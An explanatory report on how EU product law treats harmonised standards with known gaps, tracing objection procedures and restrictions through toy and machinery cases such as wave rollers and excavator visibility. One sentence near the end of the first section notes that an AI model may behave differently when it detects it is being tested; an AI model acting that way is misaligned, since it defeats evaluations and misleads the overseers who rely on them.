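# How safety regimes should treat standards known to have gaps

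## What a presumption of conformity is and why gaps in standards matter

A presumption of conformity is a rule in European Union product law. If a manufacturer builds a product to a technical standard that the European Commission has officially listed, the authorities must assume the product meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The rule applies to toys, machinery, lifts, radio equipment and many other goods, and the EU's law on artificial intelligence also includes it.

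The arrangement depends on the standard being good enough. Some listed standards miss a hazard or control it badly. When the authorities find out, sometimes after an accident, they have to decide how much legal weight the standard should keep.

### The division of labour since 1985

Until the 1980s the European Community tended to write technical detail into its directives, one product at a time. On 7 May 1985 ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985), a resolution meant to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product". Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements, the binding safety goals that a product must meet, and standards organisations write the technical specifications. Using those specifications is voluntary, but national authorities must presume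 that a product which follows them meets the essential requirements.

According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the official handbook on this body of law, essential requirements set out results to attain or hazards to deal with, and manufacturers choose the technical solution. One product subject to such requirements is the wave roller, the ride-on toy at issue in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025). A child sits low on it, within reach of the wheels, and steers and drives it with the feet. EU toy law requires manufacturers to design out the risk from a toy's moving parts, or to keep it to the minimum inherent in using the toy, but this requirement gives no figure for the gap between wheel and frame. For that kind of detail, manufacturers can turn to EN 71-1, the European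 standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, which includes a test for openings that could trap a finger.

When a law sets broad goals, legislators do not have to amend it whenever a material or mechanism changes, because manufacturers and authorities judge a product by the technical knowledge available when it goes on the market. Standards do have to be updated to keep up with such changes, and the record there is poor. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) puts the average time to produce a harmonised standard at six years, three of them for drafting and reaching consensus. Most of the standards now on the list are more than five years old. A new type of toy can easily reach the shops under a standard whose drafters had never seen that type of toy.

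A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body drafts, at the Commission's request, to support a particular law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), only three bodies can take such a request: CEN, which covers most products, CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. All three are private associations. According to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), the experts who draft standards come from companies, research institutes and public establishments. They join through their national standards body, usually for a fee that their institution pays. Industry is the largest group at ISO, the international organisation from which almost 33% of CEN's publications come. Industry experts know how the products work, but they can also steer a standard towards what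 suits their employers.

A finished standard has no special legal force. The blogger adamleonsmith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that standards bodies could in theory adopt text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The presumption of conformity starts on the date the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. As the Commission explains in the Blue Guide, a standards body can only declare that it intends to cover a requirement, and publication turns that intention into a presumption.

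The Commission therefore has to assess a standard before listing it. It may refuse to list the standard, or list it with a restriction, which is a note naming the clauses, products or requirements for which the standard gives no presumption. These checks have become more demanding since 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice held in the *James Elliott* case that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In its evaluation, the Commission calls the added steps necessary but acknowledges that they have made the process less efficient.

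In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would repeal and replace the 2012 one, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The reasons Adach lists include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software. The Commission also wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The text was still a proposal on 3 December, when small firms used Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to ask for a stronger voice in the system.

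### What the presumption does

A manufacturer is free to ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means, and with more detailed documentation, that the product meets the essential requirements. It might do this with a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps in whatever specification it used instead. Naming a harmonised standard in the paperwork gains the manufacturer nothing unless it also applies the clauses.

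For those who do apply them, the burden of proof moves. Without the presumption, the company must show that its wave roller is safe. With it, as Gornet and Maxwell note, the company no longer has to prove compliance, and an authority that wants the toy off the shelves must show what is wrong with it. The authority can succeed, because the presumption is rebuttable and gives way to evidence. The 1985 resolution already obliged a member state to act against a dangerous product even when its papers were in order. The state then had to give the Commission its reasons, and one of the reasons on offer was "a shortcoming in the standards themselves". The ministers who designed the system expected some standards to be faulty, and they provided for a faulty one to lose its place on the list. (The present route is the formal objection, by which a member state or the European Parliament contests a standard.)

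Toy law grants the presumption to toys that conform to "harmonised standards or parts thereof", but only for the requirements that those standards or parts cover. A manufacturer who needs only some of the clauses can therefore apply just those, but conforming to a clause about one hazard gives no presumption about another. A harmonised standard need not cover every essential requirement in the law. It must make clear which ones it aims to cover, usually in an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches clauses to requirements.

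The manufacturer remains responsible for everything outside those limits and for the risk assessment, even when it follows a listed standard fully. The European Commission states in the Blue Guide that the manufacturer must check whether the standard covers all the product's risks. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, likewise warns users in *Presumption of conformity* that listing does not guarantee that a standard covers all the necessary aspects.

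Following the standard is legally voluntary but close to compulsory in business. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards* cites the view that proving conformity by other means is so burdensome that distributors often turn away products that do not follow the recognised standard. Gornet and Maxwell similarly conclude from *Fra.bo*, a 2012 Court of Justice decision, that the presumption makes every other route slower and more expensive, which alone can make a standard binding in effect. If nearly every company in a market designs to the same document, a safety gap in that document turns up in nearly every product.

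### Who checks the product

For many products, manufacturers assess conformity themselves, with no outside check before sale. In this self-assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, which allows the product to circulate throughout the EU. For other products, the law requires a notified body, an independent and usually private organisation that a member state has designated to check products or quality systems before sale. Under several EU laws, including those on toys, machinery and lifts, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards may gain access to self-assessment or to a wider choice of procedures.

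Once the product is on sale, responsibility passes to the market surveillance authorities. Each member state designates these authorities under the market surveillance rules of the European Union (2024) to make sure that products on its territory comply with the law. They work largely by spot checks and can order a product off the market.

A gap in a listed standard weakens all of these checks at once. A manufacturer assessing its own toy tends to check only what the standard covers. A notified body must accept the presumption for the requirements that the standard covers. The market surveillance authority may be the first to see the injuries, but it starts with the burden of proof.

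### Three kinds of gap

A standard that openly leaves out a requirement does little harm, because following it creates no presumption that a product meets that requirement. The harm comes when a standard is meant to cover a requirement but does so inadequately, because a product that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirement when it may not. A known gap is a hazard that the law requires manufacturers to control, that the standard does not adequately control, and that the authority knows about. The wave roller can illustrate three ways such gaps arise.

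A standard may have no rule for a particular hazard. EN 71-1 covered the driving mechanisms of toys, but its definition of a driving mechanism left out wave rollers, whose wheel turns close to the seat while the child's hands are free. Germany, which contested the standard in January 2024, also found no rule in it to prevent a turning handlebar from crushing a finger or hand.

A standard can address a hazard but control only part of the danger. EN 71-1 had a general clause on finger entrapment in ride-on toys, and the responsible CEN committee argued that a toy that met the clause might have prevented the injury behind the German complaint or made it less severe. That may be true, but the European Commission concluded that the relevant clauses gave children too little protection against crushed and sheared fingers and hands, and that wave rollers built to those clauses could cause similar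 accidents.

A safety test may not measure what it claims to measure. The committee's argument rested on test rods of 5 mm and 12 mm diameter. By its account, an opening fails if it admits the smaller rod but not the larger one. Such rods measure the width of an opening. Suppose a wave roller passed this test, but its turning wheel still dragged in a child's finger. The width result would be correct, but everyone would have misread it as showing that fingers were safe. This example is hypothetical, since the Commission did not find the rod test itself invalid.

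The type of gap matters because some gaps are harder to find and mark off than others. Anyone with a list of hazards and a copy of the standard can spot a missing rule. Finding a weak rule takes more work, usually comparing the standard's limit with the injuries that happen despite it. An invalid test is the hardest to detect from compliance records, because every record shows a pass and repeating the test gives the same result. The flaw shows up only when someone measures the hazard another way or accidents occur.

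### The regulator's choice

An authority that knows of a gap has four broad options. The first is to leave the full presumption in place and wait for the standards body to revise the text. Manufacturers keep their legal certainty, but products with the uncovered hazard continue to enter the market presumed to conform, possibly for years.

At the other extreme, it can remove the presumption entirely by withdrawing the standard's reference from the Official Journal. That would have been drastic for EN 71-1, which covers the mechanical and physical properties of toys in general. Makers of toys without wheels would have lost the presumption of conformity that came from clauses nobody had complained about.

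A partial presumption lies between these. It covers some legal requirements or hazards and expressly excludes others. The European Commission chose this option in September 2025 for wave rollers, a type of toy. It removed the presumption for the two faulty clauses as they apply to wave rollers, and left the standard's legal effect otherwise unchanged.

The authority can also attach conditions, so that a manufacturer gets the benefit of the standard only if it does something more. Under EU law on radio equipment, for example, the Commission may publish the conditions under which compliance with a harmonised standard is possible when that standard has shortcomings.

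A partial presumption was probably the right answer for the wave roller, because the Commission could name the product, the clauses and the legal requirement. But if the doubt is about the test itself, the authority may not know which parts of the standard are reliable. A restriction that covers the wrong parts can then give people unwarranted confidence in the rest.

The choice now arises for AI because the EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC have been drafting, and lets providers of certain high-risk systems assess themselves if they apply those standards. Some gaps in AI testing are already well known. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and it may have capabilities that nobody tested for.

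## How a gap is put on record: the objection procedure and the toy cases

Before the Commission restricts or withdraws a presumption, someone has to make the case that the standard is faulty. Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets out the general procedure, called a formal objection. Toys have their own, slightly different procedure, which Germany used in the wave roller case.

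### The steps of an objection

Under Article 11, only a member state or the European Parliament may object. Parliament has this right because it passes laws on an equal footing with the Council, according to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation.

The objector must tell the Commission, with a detailed explanation, that the standard "does not entirely satisfy the requirements which it aims to cover". Because of the word "entirely", one weak clause is enough for an objection. The wording does not require that anyone has been injured. The words "aims to cover" mean that a government cannot use the procedure to complain about a hazard the standard openly leaves out, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity for that hazard. The government also cannot argue that the legal requirement itself is too lenient.

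The Commission must notify interested parties before it decides. It does so on a public web page, the *Notification system*, and since July 2016 the parties have had four weeks to comment. The Commission must also consult the committee for the law in question or, if there is none, experts in the sector. These committees are made up of member state representatives, so an objecting government has to argue its case before other governments.

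If the Commission has not yet listed a standard, it can list it, list it with a restriction, or refuse to list it. If the standard is already listed, the Commission can leave the listing alone, add a restriction, or withdraw it. For a new listing, the Commission must take account of the committee's opinion but can depart from it. For an existing listing, a qualified majority of member states in the committee can block the Commission's draft decision. Keeping a faulty standard off the list is therefore legally easier than correcting one already on it. There is a case for this difference, since manufacturers will have designed products around the listed standard, but it makes a gap that the Commission missed in its first assessment harder to deal with.

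After the decision, the Commission informs the standards body and, if necessary, asks it to revise the text. Article 11 sets no deadline for the decision and does not provide for suspending the presumption in the meantime.

Article 11 does not apply where a product law has its own objection procedure, as the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 does. Article 14 of that directive, in *Chapter III Conformity of Toys*, lets a member state or the Commission bring a standard before the committee, but does not mention Parliament. The committee must consult the European standards bodies and give its opinion "without delay", but here too the Commission has no deadline. The possible outcomes are the same as under Article 11. Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025) explains that the new Toy Safety Regulation does not replace the directive until 1 August 2030, so this procedure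 will matter for some time.

### Germany's case against EN 71-1

A wave roller has one steered wheel and two supporting wheels, and the child moves it by pushing with alternate feet. *EU Sets Restrictions for Wave Rollers* (2025), by the testing company SGS, gives this description and adds that the child's hands should normally be on the handlebars. Germany, however, stressed that the hands are free. According to the European Commission's September 2025 decision, Germany was concerned that the turning wheel could pull fingers into the gap between wheel and fork and crush them, shear them or tear them off.

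Germany lodged its objection in January 2024, after an accident, but most of its argument was about the structure of EN 71-1. The standard had rules for particular ride-on toys, such as toy bikes and scooters, and for particular parts, such as driving and folding mechanisms. It had no general rule protecting fingers and hands from crushing and shearing points on ride-on toys, so it did not cover this hazard on wave rollers.

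The Commission published the objection on 28 February 2024. In response, CEN/TC 52, the technical committee responsible for the standard, asked for more details of the accident and the toy, and asked which test rod appeared in one of Germany's photographs. It argued that if the rod was the smaller one, and the gaps were as narrow as they looked, the toy breached the existing clause on finger entrapment, so compliance might have prevented or lessened the injury. But it also said that its working group was already revising the standard to deal with the shortcomings Germany had identified. The draft contained new requirements on the crushing and shearing of fingers.

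The point about compliance is logically sound. The presumption covers toys that follow the standard, so an accident with a toy that did not follow it is evidence against the manufacturer and weak evidence about the safety of compliant toys.

CEN/TC 52's argument rested on little evidence and did not fully address the hazard. The committee was working from a photograph and had to ask what the photograph showed. Its claim that compliance might only have reduced the severity of the injury implies that a compliant toy could still have hurt the child. The rod test it relied on measures the width of an opening but not the pull of a turning wheel.

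Germany replied that the standard did not address the wheel pulling on a hand, a finger being sheared, or a handlebar turning. Measuring that one toy could not refute this. Germany added that various similar products on the market had similar problems, so its case did not depend on one toy or one accident.

Germany also argued that the revision proved the gap, because if clause 4.15 needed new requirements for new risk areas, the current version could not be covering those risks adequately. Taken alone, this argument is too broad. Standards bodies revise their texts for many reasons, and by Germany's reasoning almost any revision that raised the level of protection would prove the earlier version inadequate.

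Elsewhere, the Commission does not treat a revision as proof of a gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/867* (2021) listed a new edition of the standard for electric toys, with updated rules on access to coin and button batteries. The stated purpose was a higher level of protection, yet the old edition kept its presumption of conformity until 21 February 2022, almost nine months later. If a revision always proved a gap, the Commission should have ended that presumption at once. Such a rule would also give technical committees a reason to keep quiet about planned improvements until the new text was ready.

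The revision was stronger evidence of a gap in the case of wave rollers than revisions usually are, because CEN/TC 52 had itself presented it as a response to the shortcomings in Germany's objection, which comes close to admitting them. Even so, Germany's better argument was the simpler one, that anyone could read EN 71-1 and see that the rules were missing.

The member states' committee discussed the objection on 18 April 2024, and the Commission also examined the standard with its Expert Group on Toy Safety. On 9 September 2025 the Commission sided with Germany. Its decision leaves open whether the toy in the accident complied with the standard. That seems right, because a standard can lack a rule even if the toy that drew attention to the gap also broke a different rule. The accident prompted the objection, but the Commission decided it by comparing the standard's text with the legal requirement.

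### Why the other clauses kept their presumption

The restriction covers clause 3.19, which defines a driving mechanism, and clause 4.15.1, but only for wave rollers. Makers of wave rollers can still rely on the rest of EN 71-1, and makers of toy scooters can still rely on clause 4.15.1. The Commission had restricted part of a standard before, notably for excavators.

The Commission left the other clauses alone because Germany had not objected to them. This reason is procedural, not a finding that those clauses are good. It is still defensible, because the Commission had assessed the standard before listing it and no one had offered evidence against the remaining clauses.

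The boundary is less satisfactory for the toys it leaves out. Germany had complained more broadly that EN 71-1 lacked a general rule on fingers and hands for ride-on toys, but the Commission restricted the presumption for only one product, defined partly by its foot steering. A toy with equally exposed wheels but hand steering falls outside that definition and keeps its full presumption. Such toys may well be safer, since steering keeps the hands busy, but the decision does not examine them.

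The restriction took effect on 10 September 2025, the day it was published, with no transition period. From then on, manufacturers of wave rollers needed a third-party check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2519* (2025), a routine update adopted three months later, replaced two other toy standards but let manufacturers use the old editions until 16 June 2027. The difference makes sense because a grace period for wave rollers would have prolonged a presumption that the Commission had just found unjustified.

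However, products can remain on sale after a restriction. On 1 June 2026 Germany notified the other member states of a measure against a "foot-steered Children's vehicle, Swing Roller, Foot Twister", according to ICSMS's *New Notification Alert* (2026), an automatic message from the EU's market surveillance database. The description fits a wave roller. The other states had until 30 August to object.

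### Corrections without an objection

The Commission can also correct a standard when it lists it, without waiting for a government to object, as it did for finger paints. The 2018 edition of the finger-paint standard, EN 71-7, allowed up to 0.5% of the preservative climbazole. After CEN published that edition, the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety, which advises the Commission, adopted an addendum to its earlier opinion on the substance. The European Commission's 2021 decision records that the listing carried a note limiting the presumption of conformity to paints with no more than 0.2% climbazole.

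A paint with 0.4% climbazole therefore complied with the standard but had no presumption of conformity on that point. CEN lowered the limit to 0.2% in the next edition, which the Commission listed in May 2021, and the old edition came off the list that November. The correction was easy to write because the gap was a single number. It required a scientific body that was already studying the substance, but not an accident or a government objection.

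Sometimes the law changes before the standard does. In its August 2018 list, the European Commission added notes to EN 71-3, the standard on how much of certain elements may migrate out of toy materials. One note gave new limits for lead from 28 October 2018, including 2.0 mg/kg for dry or pliable material, because a 2017 directive had changed them. Another did the same for chromium (VI) from November 2019. Manufacturers therefore had the correct limits before they took effect.

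The note on EN 71-12 deals with the opposite mismatch, where the standard is stricter than the law. EN 71-12 limits N-nitrosamines, which are often carcinogenic, to 0.01 mg/kg and N-nitrosatable substances to 0.1 mg/kg, while the Toy Safety Directive allows 0.05 and 1 mg/kg. A toy with 0.03 mg/kg of N-nitrosamines therefore fails the standard but meets the legal limit. The European Commission attached an "informative note" with both sets of figures, which was still in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/740* (2023) as it stood in September 2025. The note does not weaken the presumption, but it keeps manufacturers and authorities from mistaking the stricter figures for legal limits.

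These labels are easy to misread. The wave-roller text is headed "Restriction", and the text on EN 71-12 is headed "Informative note". The climbazole text was headed "Note", although it did reduce the presumption. Manufacturers have to read the text itself to find out whether it reduces the presumption.

### How long the toy cases took

Germany had earlier objected to another toy standard, EN 71-2 on flammability, though that case is less well documented. The European Commission's *Formal objection against EN 71-2:2011-09* (2020), dated 10 February 2020, pairs Germany's objection with a draft decision. The complete list of toy standards from May 2021 still included EN 71-2 without any restriction. That November, the Commission listed a new edition, which it called clearer and more precise. The old edition stayed valid until 15 May 2022, according to Bureau Veritas. Whatever the Commission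 thought of Germany's objection, manufacturers could use the contested text with its full presumption of conformity for 27 months after the notice.

The table gives the time from the earliest dated step in each case to the change in the list.

| Standard | Earliest dated step | Change in the list | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 71-1, wave rollers | Germany's objection, January 2024 | Restriction, 10 September 2025 | About 20 months |
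| EN 71-2, flammability | Notice of Germany's objection, 10 February 2020 | New edition, 16 November 2021; end of old edition, 15 May 2022 | 21 months; 27 months |
| EN 71-3, lead | Publication of new legal limits, 27 April 2017 | Corrective note, August 2018 | About 16 months, but before the limits applied |
| EN 71-7, climbazole | Scientific advice, after CEN published the 2018 edition | Corrected edition, 31 May 2021 | At most about three and a half years, with a note limiting the presumption in the meantime |
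| EN 71-12, better test method | New edition, 2016 | Listing of that edition, 31 May 2021 | About five years |

Most of these figures understate how long the problem existed. The Commission did not date the accident in its wave-roller decision, so the count has to start at the objection and omits the time spent investigating the accident and writing the objection. The EN 71-12 figure instead measures how long a better test took to gain legal effect. The 2016 edition could detect N-nitrosamines at lower levels, but the 2013 edition remained on the list until November 2021.

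In the wave-roller case, the objection, its publication and the committee's discussion all fell within about three months. The decision came nearly 17 months later, and the Commission did not explain the wait. Some of that time may have gone to the work with the expert group. Throughout, manufacturers could sell new wave rollers with a full presumption of conformity, even though CEN/TC 52 had acknowledged that it was working on the shortcomings.

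The revision was almost finished when the restriction arrived. According to SGS's *Status of EU Toy Standards*, CEN published a new edition of EN 71-1, with changes for ride-on toys, in January 2026. But a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is listed in the Official Journal, and at the end of February the new edition had no publication date there.

The Commission next changed the toy list on 11 September 2026, with Implementing Decision 2026/2032. Its title on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers chemistry sets, formamide in foam toys and certain flame retardants. CEN had published standards on the last two in February 2025, and SGS still recorded those standards as unlisted a year later, so listing them appears to have taken about 19 months. The title does not mention ride-on toys or EN 71-1, so the decision seems to have left the wave-roller restriction unchanged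 a year after it began.

### Gaps that never reach the Commission

The law does not require an accident before a government can object to a standard, but an accident makes the objection much easier to argue. The wave-roller case began with an injury, and CEN/TC 52's first response was to ask about it. A government that objected on the text alone would have to persuade other governments that a hazard was real before anyone had been hurt. With climbazole, a standing scientific committee had already made the case that the hazard was real. No comparable body appears in the wave-roller record, and authorities may often not look closely at the standard for a toy with a new mechanism until a child has been injured.

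The procedure is also open to only a few objectors. Parents, consumer groups, testing laboratories and hospitals that treat crushed fingers cannot lodge an objection. They can comment once the Commission has published someone else's, but before that they have to persuade a national authority or, for toys, the Commission to act. The people who wrote the standard cannot start the procedure either. CEN/TC 52 could revise EN 71-1, but it could not have the presumption restricted while it did so.

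The European Commission's web page lists only 43 objection notices from June 2013 to December 2025, across all products. Ten date from a single day in December 2015 and concern construction products such as flooring, concrete slabs and tanks. Only three concern toys, and Germany raised at least two of those. The third, from March 2017, was against an earlier edition of EN 71-1. The low count could mean that most standards are sound or that most gaps go unreported. The wave-roller case gives some support to the second explanation, since Germany found several similar products on sale under a standard that had no rule for them.

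The public record is also poor at showing how objections end. In spring 2026, at least seven months after the decision, the Commission's page still listed the wave-roller objection as pending. A manufacturer who checked there would have learned that Germany had objected, but not that the presumption no longer applied.

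## How a restriction is worded: the machinery record

A manufacturer learns the limits of a standard's legal effect from the text printed beside the standard's name in the Official Journal. The toy list has few such texts, but the machinery list, which covers products from excavators to electric bicycles, has more. The Commission had to rewrite one of the machinery texts because it was unclear.

### The parts of a restriction

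A full restriction identifies the faulty clause, the machines affected, any other standard that must be in use for the fault to matter, and the legal requirements that the manufacturer can no longer presume it meets. One of the few notices with all four, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022), concerns EN 474-1, the general safety standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators, loaders and dozers.

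The restriction concerns clause 5.8.1 of EN 474-1, on the operator's field of view. It applies only to hydraulic excavators, where EN 474-1 is combined with EN 474-5, the standard for those machines. The affected requirements are points 1.2.2 and 3.2.1 in Annex I of the Machinery Directive, the EU's 2006 law on machine safety. Both concern what the driver can see, the first when starting the machine and the second while operating it.

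The combination matters because EN 474 is a series in which Part 1 sets the general rules and each other part adds to or changes them for one type of machine. A manufacturer gets the presumption of conformity only by applying Part 1 together with the part for its machine, so a rule in Part 1 can be good enough for a dozer but too weak for an excavator. Under this notice, a dozer maker keeps the presumption on visibility.

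An engineer reading a restriction notice needs the clause number to know which part of the standard to stop relying on, and the requirement number to know what the company must now prove some other way. If the two do not match, the notice is nearly useless, as happened with EN 474-1 in 2021.

### EN 474-1: two petitions and a warning

The case began when a member of the public sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal workplace accidents in Germany involving earth-moving machinery. The petitioner blamed poor visibility from the driver's seat. According to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), manufacturers had designed the machines to EN 474-1.

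That makes these accidents better evidence against the standard than the wave-roller accident was, since nobody established whether that toy complied. They are not proof on their own, because a badly organised building site or a careless driver can also kill someone. The Commission therefore examined the standard with the member states' committee and concluded that drivers of machines built to EN 474-1 could not see well enough to work without risk to themselves or others.

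The European association of construction equipment manufacturers (CECE, 2017) dates the notice of the formal objection to 27 March 2014. The restriction appeared in the Official Journal on 8 January 2015 and took effect twenty days later, ten months after the notice. The wave-roller case took about twice as long.

The 2015 text, headed "Warning", removed the presumption for clause 5.8.1 and the two visibility requirements. It applied to every kind of earth-moving machine. The European Commission presented it as a stopgap "pending a suitable revision of that standard".

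### What the revision had to fix

CECE lists five recommendations that the market surveillance authorities for machinery gave the standards bodies. Drivers should have a direct view where possible. Mirrors and monitors for reversing should be in front of the driver, and moving parts such as the boom should not block these aids. Manufacturers should not use systems in which the driver looks at one mirror through another.

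The authorities' remaining recommendation was to shorten the object used to test the view close to the machine from 1.5 m to 1.0 m. A driver who can see only the top of a 1.5 m post may not see a worker kneeling in the same place. A machine could therefore pass the test with the taller object and still have a blind spot big enough to hide a person, so at least part of the gap came from the test itself.

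Cameras were already available, and KAN, the German occupational safety body, considered them mature and usually better than mirrors. It wanted the standards to reflect this. But the test method was part of ISO 5006, an international standard, so a European correction had to wait until experts from around the world agreed. They approved a draft unanimously in April 2016.

In November 2016 BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the building trade, told the Commission's machinery working group that the draft was not good enough because it dealt with reversing machines and did not take sufficient account of machines that move while they work. CECE objected that this was a completely new topic, missing from the five recommendations the project was based on. It proposed leaving the matter to a later revision and asked the Commission to lift the warning as soon as the amended EN 474-1 came out.

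CECE had a fair complaint about procedure, because its members had spent more than two years on an agreed list of tasks and the list was now growing. But the directive requires that the driver can see well enough to operate the machine safely. Finishing the five tasks would not show that a machine met this requirement if it could still run people over while digging rather than reversing.

In March 2019 the Commission narrowed the warning to hydraulic excavators, listing the 2018 version of EN 474-1 with a restriction on the same clause and the same requirements for those machines only. Makers of loaders, dozers and other earth-moving machines regained the presumption of conformity on visibility. The later decisions do not mention BG BAU's criticism, but the narrower restriction is consistent with it, because an excavator's whole upper body swings round as it digs.

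The 2013 version remained valid until 19 September 2020, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/436* (2019). For eighteen months, a loader maker had a presumption of conformity on visibility only if it used the new version.

### The notice that confused two faults

By 2021 the Commission had found a second fault in EN 474-1, this one concerning quick couplers, which let an excavator driver change buckets without much manual work. If the coupler does not lock properly, the bucket can fall off. The standard did not require an active warning or monitoring system to alert the driver to a bad connection.

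On 15 October 2021 the Commission listed the next version of the standard, from 2019, with a notice that was supposed to deal with this. The notice cited Annex B.2, which covers quick couplers, but removed the presumption for requirements 1.2.2 and 3.2.1, which cover visibility. The drafters had paired the clause from one restriction with the requirements from the other.

Read literally, the notice left both known gaps covered by the presumption. It stated that the coupler rules gave no presumption about what the driver could see, but nobody would have expected them to. It did not mention clause 5.8.1, so the visibility clause seemed to have regained its full legal effect. It also did not mention falling objects, so the coupler rules seemed to keep their legal effect for that hazard.

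The European Commission corrected this in April 2022, after the faulty notice had been in force for 180 days. It explained that the text "confuses two separate shortcomings" and replaced it with two notices. One restored the visibility restriction for excavators. The other removed the presumption for the coupler rules on excavators and backhoe loaders, this time for the requirements on safe design and falling objects.

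The Commission had made another mistake in October 2021, when it replaced the 2018 version with no transition period, even for companies whose machines had neither fault. In April 2022 it relisted the 2018 version for the period from 15 October 2021 to 11 October 2022. That correction was retroactive, but the two new safety notices were not. The difference is defensible, because it would be unfair to take a presumption away from a company for months when the official text appeared to grant it.

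The republished 2018 version carried only the notice on visibility. An excavator maker that used it could therefore rely on its coupler rules without restriction until October 2022. The Commission did not say whether those rules were any better. If they were not, the presumption still covered the second gap for six months after the Commission had described that gap in print.

These documents contain small errors throughout. The 2022 decision wrongly describes quick couplers as devices for attaching excavators to earth-moving machinery. It also restored a correction sheet for the main standard on household appliances, which the Commission had left out by mistake in March 2019. Until 2023 the machinery list was spread over two legal acts, and the Commission published summaries to combine them, such as the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the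 Official Journal* (2021), which has the same date as the confused notice. Mistakes are to be expected in a list like this, but a mistake in a restriction is worse than most because it can restore a presumption of conformity.

The form of the restrictions made the 2021 error more likely. A restriction applies to one edition of a standard and does not carry over to the next, even if the hazard remains. Each time CEN amended EN 474-1, someone at the Commission had to decide whether the old fault remained and rewrite the notice. The error first appeared in the second rewrite, which also had to add a new fault.

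### How long the visibility gap lasted

On 2 August 2023, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* finally listed a revised EN 474 series without restrictions. The table shows how the legal position on visibility changed up to then.

| Period | Main version on the list | Machines without a presumption on visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2013 to 27 January 2015 | 2013 version, no restriction | None |
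| 28 January 2015 to 18 March 2019 | 2013 version, with warning | All earth-moving machines |
| 19 March 2019 to 14 October 2021 | 2018 version, with narrower notice | Hydraulic excavators |
| 15 October 2021 to 12 April 2022 | 2019 version, with confused notice | None, on a literal reading |
| 13 April 2022 to 1 August 2023 | 2019 version, with two notices | Hydraulic excavators |
| From 2 August 2023 | 2022 version, no restriction | Only excavators built to the 2019 version, which expired on 2 February 2025 |

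For excavators, nine years and four months passed between the notice of the objection and the arrival of an unrestricted standard. For the other machines, it took just under five years. Neither figure includes the time before March 2014, when the accidents happened and the petitioner wrote to Parliament.

The presumption was wrong for about 16 of the 112 months that the excavator gap lasted after the objection, about ten before the first restriction and six under the confused notice. During the other 96, excavator makers had to show by other means that their drivers could see. The restriction therefore gave most of the legal protection of a corrected standard, years before one existed. But it did not tell manufacturers how to build a cab with a good view, so they had to work that out alone or from guidance.

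The long delay also shows how open-ended "pending a suitable revision" can be. The 2015 warning had no end date and set no deadline for the standards bodies. Manufacturers wanted the warning lifted, which gave them a reason to hurry, but also a reason to settle for the smallest revision that would get it lifted.

### Faults that come from another standard

Sometimes the faulty rule is in a different document. Six paragraphs of EN 13241, the product standard for industrial, commercial and garage doors and gates, refer the reader to EN 12453:2000, an older standard on the safety of power-operated doors. The restriction excludes the reference but not the paragraphs themselves. A manufacturer that relies on the older standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the requirements on moving parts and protective devices.

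EN 12635, on installing and using such doors, also refers to EN 12453:2000, and its restriction removes the presumption for eight requirements instead of two. One outdated standard therefore accounts for two of the restrictions on the machinery list. The European Commission lists a newer edition of EN 12453, from 2017 with a 2021 amendment, without any restriction, so manufacturers can use that instead. The two restrictions remain necessary because the older texts still refer to the 2000 edition.

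The restriction on EN ISO 11850, the general safety standard for forestry machinery, also extends to a second standard. EN ISO 11850 allowed the first step up to the cab to be as high as 700 mm, instead of 550 mm, on wheeled skidders, which drag felled trees, and wheeled feller-bunchers, which cut and gather trees. The Commission found that the standard did not deal with ergonomics and safe access at that height, and that people might slip, trip or fall.

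The Commission acted without waiting for an objection, as it had with the finger paints. It examined the standard, including a 2022 amendment, with member states and other interested parties in its machinery expert group. It then restricted the amended version in the same decision that listed it, so that version never had a full presumption for the step. This is a better order than the one for EN 474-1, where the Commission acted only after people had died and someone had petitioned Parliament.

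The protection was still incomplete, because the previous version, without the 2022 amendment, stayed on the list without restriction until 2 February 2025. The decision does not specify which version introduced the higher step, so manufacturers may have been able to keep using that step with a full presumption of conformity for another eighteen months.

The text of the restriction is also hard to use. It excludes "paragraph 4.4 a), first paragraph, first indentation" and part of a table in EN ISO 2867, which covers access to earth-moving machinery. It does not mention 700 mm, 550 mm, skidders or feller-bunchers, which appear only in the decision's introductory recitals, some way from the list. A designer with both standards open could work out the meaning, but one sentence giving the two heights would have been simpler.

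### Clause numbers, requirements and plain words

The clearest machinery notice is for EN ISO 19085-3, which covers computer-controlled machines for boring and routing wood. It cites a single point of the 2017 edition and the number of the legal requirement, and adds that under that requirement guards and protective devices "must not be easy to by-pass", so a reader who has never seen the directive can tell what is wrong. CEN revised the standard in 2021, and the Commission listed the new edition without a restriction in August 2023.

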